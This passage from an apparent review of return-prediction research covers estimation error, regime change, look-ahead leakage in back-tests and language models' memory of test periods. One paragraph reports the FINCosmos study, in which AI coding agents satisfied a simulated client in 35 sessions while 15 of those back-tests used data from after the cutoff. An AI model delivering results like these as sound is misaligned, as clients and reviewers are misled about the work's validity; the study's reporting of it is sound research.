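A short window drops stale data sooner but leaves more estimation error. In the one-predictor example, while the slope holds at 0.2, a regression on the latest 15 years has an expected out-of-sample R-squared of 3.5%. With five years the figure is 2.4%, and with two it is about zero. Five years after the slope has fallen to zero, the five-year window does better than a 20-year window. Its expected R-squared is about −1.7%, all due to estimation error, compared with about −2.7% for the 20-year window.

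Pesaran and Timmermann showed in 2007 that the best window after a break balances the bias from old data against the variance from using only new data, according to a summary by Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. The one-predictor case shows how this works. Suppose the slope changed by $\delta$ exactly $m$ months ago, and the analyst also uses $k$ months from before the change. With noise variance close to 1, the expected loss of R-squared is

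$$L(k) = \delta^2\left(\frac{k}{m+k}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{m+k}.$$

The first term is the squared bias in the slope and the second is estimation error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k^* = \frac{m}{2\delta^2 m - 1} \quad\text{if } 2\delta^2 m > 1.$$

Five years after a change of 0.2, the best window includes about 16 months of data from before the break. During the first year the condition fails, and the best choice is to keep the whole history, because a few months of new data are too noisy to use alone. The formula assumes that the analyst knows the date and size of the break. In practice the analyst must estimate both from the same noisy returns, which is one reason some forecasters average over several windows.

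The best window also depends on the model. Capponi and colleagues derive an upper bound on forecast error with three parts: the error of the best model in the chosen class, the estimation error, and the largest difference between today's distribution and any distribution in the window. A more flexible model reduces the best model's error but increases the estimation error. A longer window reduces the estimation error but tends to increase the largest difference between distributions. They also prove that, in the worst case, no estimation method can eliminate the error caused by a changing distribution.

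In one example, the slope moves by $\eta$ each period and the true relationship also has a curved part of size $\gamma$. A linear model cannot represent the curve, which adds about $\gamma^2$ to its error. Its best window is proportional to $\eta^{-1/2}$, so if drift is four times faster, the window should be half as long. A flexible model can represent the curve but needs a longer window, proportional to $\eta^{-3/5}$, so it uses more outdated data. It forecasts better than the linear model only when drift is slow, with $\eta$ no larger than the order of $\gamma^5$.

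Their evidence from real markets is consistent with this. They forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. In each of the three recessions in that period, a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to the full history in more than half of the industries. A procedure that used past errors to choose the model and training window together had an out-of-sample R-squared of 4.9%, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession it scored 2.7%, against 0.9% for the shortest window and negative scores for longer ones. Its advantage was small in 2008, at 4.1% against 3.9%. Three recessions are a small sample, and the benchmark was a forecast of zero, so part of each score may reflect the average rise in share prices.

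### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi devised a test for whether a model's later errors are larger than its in-sample errors would lead one to expect. For each new forecast, the analyst computes a surprise loss, which for squared error is

$$SL_t = e_t^2 - \overline{e^2}_{\text{in}},$$

the new squared error minus the average squared error in the fitting sample. The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error. A large positive value indicates a forecast breakdown.

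A breakdown in this sense can occur even if the relationship has not changed. In the ten-predictor regression above, overfitting alone produces an average surprise loss of 8.25% of the variance of returns, so the analyst has to correct for it before concluding that the relationship changed. A rise in market volatility also increases squared errors, even if the slope stays the same.

The test also has little power when the predictable part of a series is small. In the example where the slope falls to zero, squared error rises from 0.9775 to 1.0225, a surprise loss of 0.045. If the errors are normal, a single month's squared error has a standard deviation of about 1.45, so the average surprise loss would take more than 4,000 months, or some 340 years, to reach two standard errors. Comparing the slopes before and after the break requires much less data, but even an analyst who knew the break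 date would need about 18 years of data after it.

### The record of equity-premium predictors

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Economists have proposed dozens of variables that might predict it, such as dividends relative to prices, interest rates, inflation and the volume of new share issues. In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) ran the same tests on the best known of these, using US data to 2005. They tested the models out of sample with walk-forward tests on an expanding window, and compared each model's errors with those of the historical average.

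Most of the models were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, and most had predicted poorly for 30 years. The earlier significance of many models had depended on the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–1975, especially the shock itself. An investor who had used the models to decide when to hold shares would not have profited from them.

The timing of the failures helps to separate the possible causes. Estimation error should have hurt the early forecasts most, because the sample used to fit the models kept growing. Welch and Goyal instead found poor forecasts late in the period. That fits relationships that changed, but it also fits relationships that never existed and that researchers had found by searching the earlier data. Guo and colleagues consider the search a likely cause, because predictors often work only in the sample of the study that proposed them.

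*Replicating Welch & Goyal (2008)* re-runs the test for the dividend-price ratio, one of the oldest predictors. It tracks the running total of the historical average's squared errors minus the model's, which rises when the model forecasts more accurately. Over the latest 30 years the test statistics were negative or close to zero, and the ratio did not convincingly beat the historical average in any of the periods tested.

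Some critics, including the economist John Cochrane, objected that out-of-sample tests often miss real predictability. Welch and Goyal accept that an in-sample test is more efficient if the model is correct and stable, but reply that nobody knows in advance whether it is, and that out-of-sample errors are a useful check. They also note that when the true slope is small, estimation error can make the regression forecast less accurate than simply predicting the average, as in the ten-predictor example.

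In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) extended the data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 newer papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A few variables still did reasonably well, so the results do not rule out predictability, but with this many candidates a few would do well by luck.

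### Models with more parameters than observations

The $p/T$ formula suggests that an analyst with little data should use a small model, but Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue for the largest model the analyst can compute. They start from 15 standard predictors and assume that returns depend on them through some unknown function. To approximate it, they take the sine and cosine of random weighted sums of the predictors, producing up to 12,000 new variables called random Fourier features. They then regress as few as 12 months of returns on these features and use the forecast as the size of next month's position in the stock market.

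The formula above does not apply to this regression, because it holds only when $p$ is well below $T$. As $p$ approaches $T$, the coefficients become unstable and the expected out-of-sample R-squared falls without limit. Beyond that point, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and "ridgeless" regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. For uncorrelated features and $c = p/T > 1$, the large-sample results that Coqueret and Laguerre build on imply

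$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} \approx \frac{R}{c} - \frac{1-R}{c-1}.$$

With a true R-squared of 1%, the score is about −11% at $c=10$ and −0.1% at $c=1{,}000$. Statisticians call this second fall in the error "double descent". In this formula, the score recovers because the forecasts shrink towards zero, but the score never becomes positive when $R$ is this small.

The argument of Kelly and colleagues depends on two further points. First, additional features can approximate the unknown curve more closely. The formula omits this gain because it holds the true signal fixed, but they prove that the gain outweighs the added estimation error under their assumptions, which include a stable relationship. Second, a market-timing strategy can make money even when its forecasts have a negative R-squared, because forecasts of the wrong size lower the R-squared, while halving every position leaves the Sharpe ratio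 unchanged.

In their back-test on US data from 1926 to 2020, most of the models had an R-squared well below zero. The strategy nevertheless improved on holding the market by up to about 0.47 in annual Sharpe ratio, with a t-statistic near 3, and it reduced its position before 14 of 15 recessions. The 0.47 is hard to interpret as a gain over the market, because when Guo and colleagues re-ran a version that Kelly and colleagues favoured, its Sharpe ratio was 0.46, against 0.51 for the market. The strategy appeared to offer a return that the market's own movements did not explain.

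Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains where that return came from. When features far outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the fitting window. The weight on a past month depends on how closely its predictors $x_s$ resemble today's $x_t$, as measured by

$$k(x_t,x_s) = \exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2}\lVert x_t-x_s\rVert^2\right),$$

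where $g$ is a bandwidth parameter that the analyst sets. Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The forecast then amounts to a momentum rule, which buys after recent gains. When the predictors become volatile, all past months look less similar, the weights fall and the strategy reduces its position. That would explain the selling before recessions without any foresight.

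Nagel tested whether the regression favored momentum because the data showed it was profitable. He added an artificial component to market returns that made gains tend to reverse, but the regression still put positive weights on recent returns and lost money. In another experiment, he replaced the predictors with artificial versions that kept their persistence and changing volatility but lost most of their predictive content. The abnormal returns were nearly the same. Both results are strong evidence that the strategy's rule did not come from the 12 months of returns.

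Guo and colleagues trace the performance to an even simpler rule. Kelly and colleagues had left the intercept out of their regression, although average returns were well above zero, so the slopes acted as one. With an intercept, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy that uses the average return of the past 12 months as its forecast. Without an intercept, and with the features centred so that they could not replace it, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12. When the analyst chose the ridge penalty each month from past data alone, the 12,000 coefficients typically had about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. Replacing the features with blocks taken from randomly chosen dates did not lower the Sharpe ratio.

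The 12-month average was itself a good timing signal before 1975 but has not been since. With the intercept, the large model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 in 1931–1974, compared with 0.46 for the market. In 1975–2020, the model's ratio was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and stress the limits on what any method can learn from small samples. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud also object that critics built the volatility-timed momentum rule after seeing the results it was meant to explain. That is a fair objection to using the rule as a benchmark, but it does not affect the experiment with reversing returns. The theory is harder to dismiss, because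 a failure with 12 months of data is weak evidence about longer samples. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) uses 180-month samples for the related problem of pricing many assets at once. It finds that a method that keeps only a few features continues to improve when it has more than 1,000 features per observation to choose from, and eventually overtakes one that keeps them all.

Coqueret and Laguerre drop the assumption of a stable relationship. They prove that, for uncorrelated features, the timing strategy's expected return is proportional to the inner product of the old and new coefficients, $\langle\beta_{\text{old}},\beta_{\text{new}}\rangle$. If every coefficient halves, so does the expected return. The expected return is zero if the new coefficients are unrelated to the old ones, and the strategy loses money on average if the new coefficients have the opposite sign.

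They then re-ran the strategy with 600 features and 12-month windows, and split the results into 15-year periods. With the original bandwidth of 2 and a light penalty, the average return was 0.52% a month in 1975–1989 and 7.24% in 2005–2019. They also tested an investor who picks the bandwidth that did best in the previous period. The table shows average monthly returns, which are large because the strategy takes very large positions.

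| Period | 600 features, light penalty, bandwidth from previous period | 600 features, light penalty, best bandwidth in hindsight | 600 features, heavy penalty, bandwidth from previous period | 15 original predictors, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1944 | 5.1% (average over bandwidths) | 25.2% | 2.8% (average over bandwidths) | 5.0% |
| 1945–1959 | 23.5% | 28.9% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| 1960–1974 | −6.8% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
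| 1975–1989 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.4% |
| 1990–2004 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| 2005–2019 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Full sample | 6.5% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 6.4% |

Choosing the bandwidth in hindsight doubled the average return under the light penalty. Under the heavy penalty, the 15 original predictors did slightly better than the 600 features made from them.

The differences between periods are weaker evidence of changing relationships than they look. Coqueret and Laguerre calculate that the strategy's volatility exceeds 100% a year, so its average monthly return over 15 years has a standard error of more than two percentage points. Even in an unchanging market, the best and worst of six such periods would typically differ by about five points, not far below the 6.7-point gap between 1975–1989 and 2005–2019.

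They also report a simulation in which the strategy earned far more once they removed the drift. But they built the simulated returns entirely from fitted coefficients and features, with no unpredictable shocks, so the simulated market was also much easier to forecast than the real one. The simulation therefore cannot show how much of the strategy's poor performance came from drift.

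## Controlled re-runs of historical back-tests: information from the future

Leakage is easier to measure than a regime change. A researcher can run a back-test twice on the same history, changing only the information the model may use, and the difference between the results is the effect of that change. This works well for models that learn only from prices, but it is harder with language models because their training text may describe what happened during the test period.

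### Timing errors in price data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *When Alpha Disappears*, using daily prices and volumes for 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones. Six kinds of model, from a simple momentum rule to neural networks, scored the stocks each day. The strategy held the top-scoring tenth in equal amounts and paid trading costs of 0.05%. The researchers fitted the models on earlier data and tested them one year at a time from 2016 to 2024, so even the faulty versions passed the usual check that a model is tested on later data than it was trained on.

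Take a decision made on Wednesday 6 March 2024. In the clean version, the program computes its inputs after the market closes that day and buys at Thursday's open. At the five-day horizon, it forecasts the return from that open to the open five trading days later. Each faulty version changes one rule:

- With centred averages, every rolling average moves forward by three trading days. A five-day average labelled 6 March then covers 5 to 11 March, so the program buys on the 7th using prices from the 7th, 8th and 11th.
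- With same-day-open execution, the program buys at Wednesday's open using Wednesday's high, low, close and volume. It can favour stocks that will rise between the morning and the close.
- With same-day-close execution, the program buys at Wednesday's closing price using inputs that include that price.
- With full-sample normalisation, the program rescales its inputs using averages and standard deviations from the whole sample, including the rest of 2024, instead of the training years alone.
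- With two-sided correlations, the program decides which stocks are related using returns from about six months on either side of 1 March.

The table shows the clean Sharpe ratio at the five-day horizon and how much each error added to it. Ridge is the penalised linear regression described earlier, LightGBM combines many small decision trees, and a transformer is the type of neural network used in most large language models.

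| | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | LightGBM, US | Transformer, US | Momentum, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Sharpe ratio | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.57 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| Same-day-open execution | +21.65 | +26.16 | +22.83 | +6.09 | +5.41 |
| Centred averages | +19.43 | +21.70 | +20.11 | +9.19 | 0.00 |
| Same-day-close execution | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.03 | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| Full-sample normalisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
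| Two-sided correlations | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.26 | 0.00 |

Full-sample normalisation adds nothing to ridge regression's back-test results because it hardly changes the ranking of the stocks, and the strategy trades only on that ranking. Using a different average shifts every stock's score by the same amount, and the coefficients adjust to a different scale, apart from a tiny effect through the penalty. The same error could matter a great deal to a rule that buys an index whenever it is below its long-run average, because an average over the whole sample includes later prices.

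Two-sided correlations show which stocks will move together, but not whether they will rise. Trading at the same day's close is unrealistic, but the strategy's inputs include none of the return it later earns. The second point seems to conflict with the century-long Dow study, in which trading a day later cut the best rule's return by more than half. The results probably differ because the Dow rule traded an index. In earlier decades, an index's closing value included old prices for shares that had not traded for hours, so the index reflected some of each day's news a day late.

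### Why the measured effects are so large

With same-day-open execution, the US ridge strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 22.33. If its daily returns were normally distributed, it would make money on about 92% of days, compared with 52% for the clean version. This result is implausible, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic rather than an estimate of how far published results are inflated. They designed both large errors as extreme cases. Centred averages contaminate all the rolling inputs at once, and same-day-open execution means the model's inputs already include most of the price move that the strategy then earns. Holding dozens of stocks also averages out much of the risk in individual shares, which raises the ratio further.

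The momentum rule ranks stocks by their return over the past 20 days. It uses no rolling averages, so centring has no effect on it. With same-day-open execution, only the last of those 20 days overlaps with the return the strategy earns, but this leak still adds 5.41 to the Sharpe ratio.

Much smaller leaks can produce results that look believable. Suppose an input has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next day's return on a single asset, both are normal with mean zero, and a trader sizes each position in proportion to the input. The annual Sharpe ratio is then

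$$SR = \sqrt{252}\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.06 gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, so an input that leaks enough information to explain only 0.36% of the variance of daily returns can make a worthless strategy look better than most passive portfolios.

Raising trading costs does not reveal the two large errors. When Zhang and colleagues raised costs to 0.5%, the clean US ridge strategy's score fell to −2.43, while both leaky versions stayed above 14. Correcting for the number of trials does not reveal the errors either, because the high scores do not come from running many trials.

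Changing the future data is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues altered the prices after each decision date in 2024 and recomputed the scores. The clean model's scores stayed the same, while the scores of the model with centred averages changed. For trades executed at the same day's open, they replaced each day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open, and the US Sharpe ratio fell by 35. An analyst can run checks like these on any back-test without knowing where the error is.

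Timing errors also occur in back-tests that AI coding agents write. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents, which had to find market data, build a back-test that respected a cutoff date, and report the results to a client played by another language model. The client was satisfied in 35 of 120 sessions. In 15 of those 35, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or filled a trade before its signal existed. The agents had five minutes per turn and hit that limit in 70% of their turns, so agents with more time might make fewer errors.

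### Survivorship bias

An analyst's choice of stocks can also introduce future information. Survivorship bias arises when a back-test leaves out companies that failed or left the market. A back-test that starts in January 2008 with today's members of the S&P 500 excludes Lehman Brothers, which was in the index until it went bankrupt that September. A current list also includes successful companies too early. Tesla joined the index in December 2020, after its shares had risen roughly eightfold that year, and a back-test using a later list would include it throughout that rise.

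Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite mutual fund research that estimates the distortion at 0.1% to 0.9% a year. Choosing a few famous stocks in hindsight can have a much larger effect. Many tests of trading agents built on language models have used Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. In the long back-tests by Li and colleagues, holding one of these four earned an average of 22% a year. Holding stocks drawn at random from historical lists of index members, including companies that later disappeared, earned 6.7%. Neither approach involves forecasting, so the gap comes from the choice of stocks, apart from some differences in the dates covered.

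Requiring a complete price history introduces the same bias. The US sample used by Zhang and colleagues contains at least 422 of its 439 companies on every day from 2010 to 2024, so very few can have left the market. The clean Sharpe ratio of 0.68 is therefore probably too high as well. The measured effects of the timing errors are less susceptible to this bias, because both versions in each comparison use the same stocks.

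### Different results from different software

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 180 stocks that all have complete prices from 2018 to 2024. This requirement excludes any company that failed during those years, although the paper gives it as the reason the sample is free of survivorship bias. The main experiment is still informative because it holds the stocks fixed and changes only the back-testing engine, the program that turns signals into trades, deducts costs and adds up returns.

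Researchers ran 15 strategies through five back-testing engines, four of them open-source Python libraries and one that they wrote themselves. Each engine used the same prices, trading rules and stated cost rates. All five agreed exactly on the one strategy that had no trading costs. With costs, the largest gap between two engines' five-year total returns was about 0.2% for simple strategies such as equal weighting, and 3.71% for a strategy that replaced its entire portfolio every month.

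Yin and colleagues put the largest gap at about $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. But the gap built up over five years, so the yearly figure should be about a fifth of that. No test produced a positive Sharpe ratio in one engine and a negative one in another. For most strategies, the choice among these five engines matters far less than a serious timing error.

The comparison probably understates the risk of picking an engine without checking it, because Yin and colleagues excluded two other engines after finding faults in them. One misaligned dates on rebalancing days, which can let a back-test use the next day's prices to decide the current day's trades. The other stopped without warning after 62 of the 1,258 trading days and charged commissions twice. They also found that Backtrader, one of the engines they kept, divides the commission rate by 100 by default, so a user who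 enters 0.15% would be charged only 0.0015% in the back-test.

### Language models trained on text about the test period

An analyst controls all the data that an ordinary forecasting model learns from, but a large language model has already learned from a huge collection of text before the analyst starts. Suppose the analyst asks a model with an October 2023 training cutoff to trade Tesla shares on 26 October 2022, and provides only news and prices available by that date. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter the next day, and Tesla's shares then fell sharply. The prompt contains none of this, but the model's training text probably included many articles about it.

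Splitting the data by date therefore does not help, because it determines what goes into the prompt but does not change what is already in the model's parameters. Time-series foundation models can have the same problem if their pretraining data cover the test period.

To look for this effect, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, first quizzed three language models on 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day or Amazon's trend over the next four weeks. Average accuracy ranged from 85% for prices to 93% for the effects of events. The models clearly had a lot of information about outcomes, but the quiz did not measure how much that information influences their trading decisions when they are not asked to recall it.

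Li and colleagues then tested five trading agents, all using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI with an October 2023 training cutoff. They altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same, which ranged from 69% to 82%. This could reflect memorised outcomes, a general tendency to rate Nvidia as a good company, or a tendency to recommend "buy" whatever the indicators show.

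A fine-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to changing one thing at a time. They further trained two small language models on data for 30 large US stocks from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training had covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to its earlier level. Training on the test period can therefore greatly improve back-test results while making the model worse at forecasting. The experiment does not show how much ordinary pretraining inflates a back-test, because a few articles among billions of pages influence a model much less than repeated training on the test data.

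### Memory and other causes of a drop

The best-known result in *Profit Mirage* comes from comparing the five agents before and after GPT-4o's cutoff. They traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

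Memory could explain these falls, but so could chance. Each period lasts only six months, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between the ratios for two independent periods has a standard error of about 2. All five agents did worse, but they used the same language model, stocks and dates, so their results are not independent evidence. Matching the periods on total market return does not control for differences in volatility or in which stocks led the market. *Profit Mirage* describes returns collapsing to "a statistical zero" in its introduction, but a fall of about half does not show that.

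A second study shows that an agent's advantage can disappear in a wider test even though its memory is left intact. Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a back-testing framework that covers two decades and includes delisted companies. They re-examined several agents, including FinMem, whose developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla for October 2022 to April 2023. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem on the same dates, it scored 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with a smaller version of that model. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance over six months.

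They then tested on stocks drawn at random from historical index lists between 2004 and 2024. Holding each stock gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for another agent, FinAgent. The language models may have seen text about almost all of this period, and the researchers did not correct for that, so testing past the training cutoff cannot explain the poor results. More likely, the earlier results depended on short periods and a handful of stocks. The poor results also show that having information about past outcomes does not guarantee good trades.

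To isolate the effect of a model's memory, a researcher needs to keep the dates, stocks and prompts fixed and change only the model's training cutoff. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DATEDGPT* with twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages collected by its cutoff. The models classified 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The researchers built a daily portfolio by buying stocks with good headlines and betting against those with bad ones.

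The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the previous year's model scored each headline, and 3.65 when the 2024 model scored all of them. Yan and colleagues made the same comparison for six versions of dated models, their own and those of two other groups, and the increase ranged from zero to 0.63. These ratios come from a daily strategy with no stated deduction for trading costs, so the differences between them are more useful than the ratios themselves.

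The increase of 0.45 suggests that memory inflates the result, but that much of this portfolio's performance does not depend on it. Part of the increase may come from other differences between the models. The 2024 model is somewhat better at general language tasks than the early ones, with an average benchmark score of 41.8 compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because they trained each model on a similar amount of text and another series of dated models performed steadily after 2014.

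They also report a larger figure, which needs careful reading. Let $s^f$ be the dated model's score for a headline and $s^b$ the 2024 model's score. They estimate

$$r = \beta_1 s^f + \beta_2(s^b-s^f) + \text{other terms},$$

where $r$ is the next day's return. They call the second term the look-ahead premium. A disagreement one standard deviation more favourable goes with a return 0.264 percentage points higher, with a t-statistic of 10.65.

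This premium does not measure how much look-ahead inflates the whole signal. The return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the score rises by only 0.047 percentage points between the dated and 2024 models, from 0.283 to 0.330. A positive $\beta_2$ can also arise without look-ahead. If two models score the tone of a headline with independent errors, the second score adds information to the first, so a second model with the same early cutoff could also produce a premium. Comparing the 2024 model with such a model would show how much of the premium comes from later text.

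### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What can go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a separate model for each date | Later text can enter through tuning data | Computing power, and a smaller model |
| Mask names | The model may recognise the company from other details | Loses legitimate knowledge about the company |
| Damp the model's recall | Some memory may remain, or useful reasoning may go | Extra computation, and access to the model's internal scores |
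| Test live | The sample stays small for years | Time |

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date offers the clearest guarantee against information from the future, provided that the dates are correct. Yan and colleagues dated each web page by when a crawler collected it, so a page could be older than its date but not newer. To teach the models to follow instructions, they used examples that a current language model wrote from old documents. A program rejected any example that used words outside its source document, apart from simple connecting words.

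Each pretraining run took about 2,000 hours on A100 chips. That is affordable for a model with 1.3 billion parameters but not for the largest models, which train on trillions of tokens. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, also point out that much of the text these models train on is recent, so there may not be enough old text to train a comparable model with an early cutoff.

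Masking replaces company names and stock symbols with labels such as "company 7". It takes little effort and works with any language model. However, a headline about company 7's chief executive buying Twitter still identifies Tesla. Masking also removes information that an investor would have had at the time, such as the company's industry, size and competitors. For example, a masked report of a product recall no longer shows whether the firm makes cars or medicines. A masked back-test can therefore understate skill.

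Jeon, in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, built a trading system that works entirely with masked names. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22 from January to 1 August 2025. The ± 0.22 is the variation between 20 runs with different random numbers, and doesn't include the much larger uncertainty, about 1.3, from having only seven months of market data. When Jeon extended the test to cover 2024 and 2025, the system did well in volatile conditions but had a smaller advantage in steadily rising markets.

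Damping recall leaves the names in place. A language model gives every possible next token a numerical score, and higher scores become higher probabilities. FinCAD, a method by Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, computes these scores twice. One prompt contains the financial data. The other gives only the company, the date and the task, with an instruction chosen to bring out remembered outcomes. The adjusted scores are

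$$(1+\alpha)\,M(\text{data prompt}) - \alpha\,M(\text{recall prompt}).$$

The strength $\alpha$ is larger when the model's confidence for a date is unusually high relative to its average for that company. This should target memory of specific events while leaving the model's overall assessment of the company intact.

On five famous US stocks from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD reduced the final portfolio value of an agent using the language model Qwen2.5-14B by an average of 45%. On Nvidia, an initial $100,000 grew to $237,000 with FinCAD and $1,089,000 without it. For Phi-4, another language model, the average reduction was 19%. In 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, FinCAD did not change Phi-4's results on any of the five stocks, and it raised Qwen's by an average of 2%.

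This pattern would be expected if FinCAD removed memory, but it does not prove that FinCAD did so. The method sets $\alpha$ to zero or close to it in 2025, so unchanged results that year do not show that it is harmless when active. All five stocks rose enormously from 2010 to 2020, so anything that made an agent hold them less often would have reduced its returns. Even without damping, Qwen earned less than an investor who bought and held each stock, so it cannot have made very good use of any memory of their price movements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell exactly how much of a change in returns comes from memory and how much from reasoning.

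They used general tests to check for damage to reasoning, with a fixed strength for each model. Across five models, the change in average accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.2 percentage points to a loss of 4.3. One model lost 21 points on a set of school mathematics problems, so the damage can be serious for particular tasks.

The same researchers compared FinCAD with masking by having 11 language models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average agreement was 0.78 without any remedy, 0.85 with FinCAD, 0.55 when they masked the fund's name during the earlier period, and 0.48 when they told the models more firmly not to use future information.

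These figures are tentative because they rest on 11 models and a single later year, and the improvement from FinCAD disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B. The lower agreement under masking does not directly measure lost company knowledge, since masking an index fund's name hides little of it. The earlier runs used a masked name and the 2025 runs used the real one, so they differed in more than the year.

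Merchant and Levy damp recall with two small helper models. They train one on information to forget and the other on information to keep, and adjust the large model's scores by the difference between them:

$$\ell_{\text{adjusted}} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{keep}}-\ell_{\text{forget}}).$$

If the helper trained on later events gives a token a much higher score than the other helper does, the adjustment makes that token less likely. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the method substantially reduced recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. Two 4-billion-parameter helpers together add roughly 30% to the computation per token, whereas FinCAD's second prompt requires another pass through the full model. But the helpers need suitable training text, and the adjustment can become unreliable if they format their answers differently from the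 large model. Both methods require the model's internal scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

Live testing avoids the problem because the model makes its forecast before the outcome exists. Testing on past dates after the training cutoff is quicker, but it protects only against the language model's memory. If developers designed the agent after those dates, they may have chosen its prompts and trading rules knowing what happened. The test is then live only for the language model, and for the agent it is at best held-out. Either way the sample is short, and developers have to start it again when they switch to a new language model.

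## Observed records: what happened after the back-test

A single strategy's live record is usually too short to show whether its back-test was sound. With hundreds of records, much of the luck averages out, and researchers can compare strategies that received different amounts of tuning or publicity.

### Trading algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian ran a website where members wrote trading algorithms and back-tested them. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, followed 888 of these algorithms for at least six months after the back-test. The back-tested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

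That sounds damning, but six months of returns are so noisy that even perfectly honest back-tests would explain little. Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and never change, and nobody tunes an algorithm or picks it for its score. The sampling errors have variance $1/y_1$ for a back-test of $y_1$ years and $1/y_2$ for a later record of $y_2$ years. The two scores have only the true part in common, so their squared correlation is

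$$R^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1/y_1}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1/y_2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, a five-year back-test and a six-month period afterwards, the two factors are 0.56 and 0.11, so the R-squared is about 6%. The table shows how the R-squared varies, assuming a five-year back-test and no overfitting in every case.

| Standard deviation of true Sharpe ratios | Later record of 6 months | Later record of 2 years | Later record of 5 years |
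|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 18.5% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 55.6% | 69.4% |

A standard deviation of 0.37 would give the 2.5% that Wiecki and colleagues report as their upper limit. That spread is plausible for a group of algorithms written by amateurs, so the figure could be this low without overfitting.

Overfitting would barely change the correlation. If every back-test overstated the true Sharpe ratio by exactly 1, the correlation would stay the same, because adding a constant to one variable never changes a correlation. If the overstatement varied between algorithms with a standard deviation of 0.3, unrelated to skill, the R-squared in the main example would drop from 6.2% to 5.1%. The size of the correlation is therefore only weak evidence about whether the back-tests were overfitted.

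In the same study, the more back-tests a member had run on an algorithm, the larger the gap between its back-tested and later performance. Searching for the best back-test would produce this pattern, whereas a general change in markets would do so only if it happened to hurt the heavily tested algorithms most. Members with poor ideas may also have kept testing for longer, but a poor idea lowers both scores and doesn't change the gap between them.

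### Strategies sold by banks

The average change from back-test to live record is a better test of whether back-tests overstate skill than the correlation between the two. If nobody chose the strategies for their back-test scores and nothing else changed, the average change would be close to zero.

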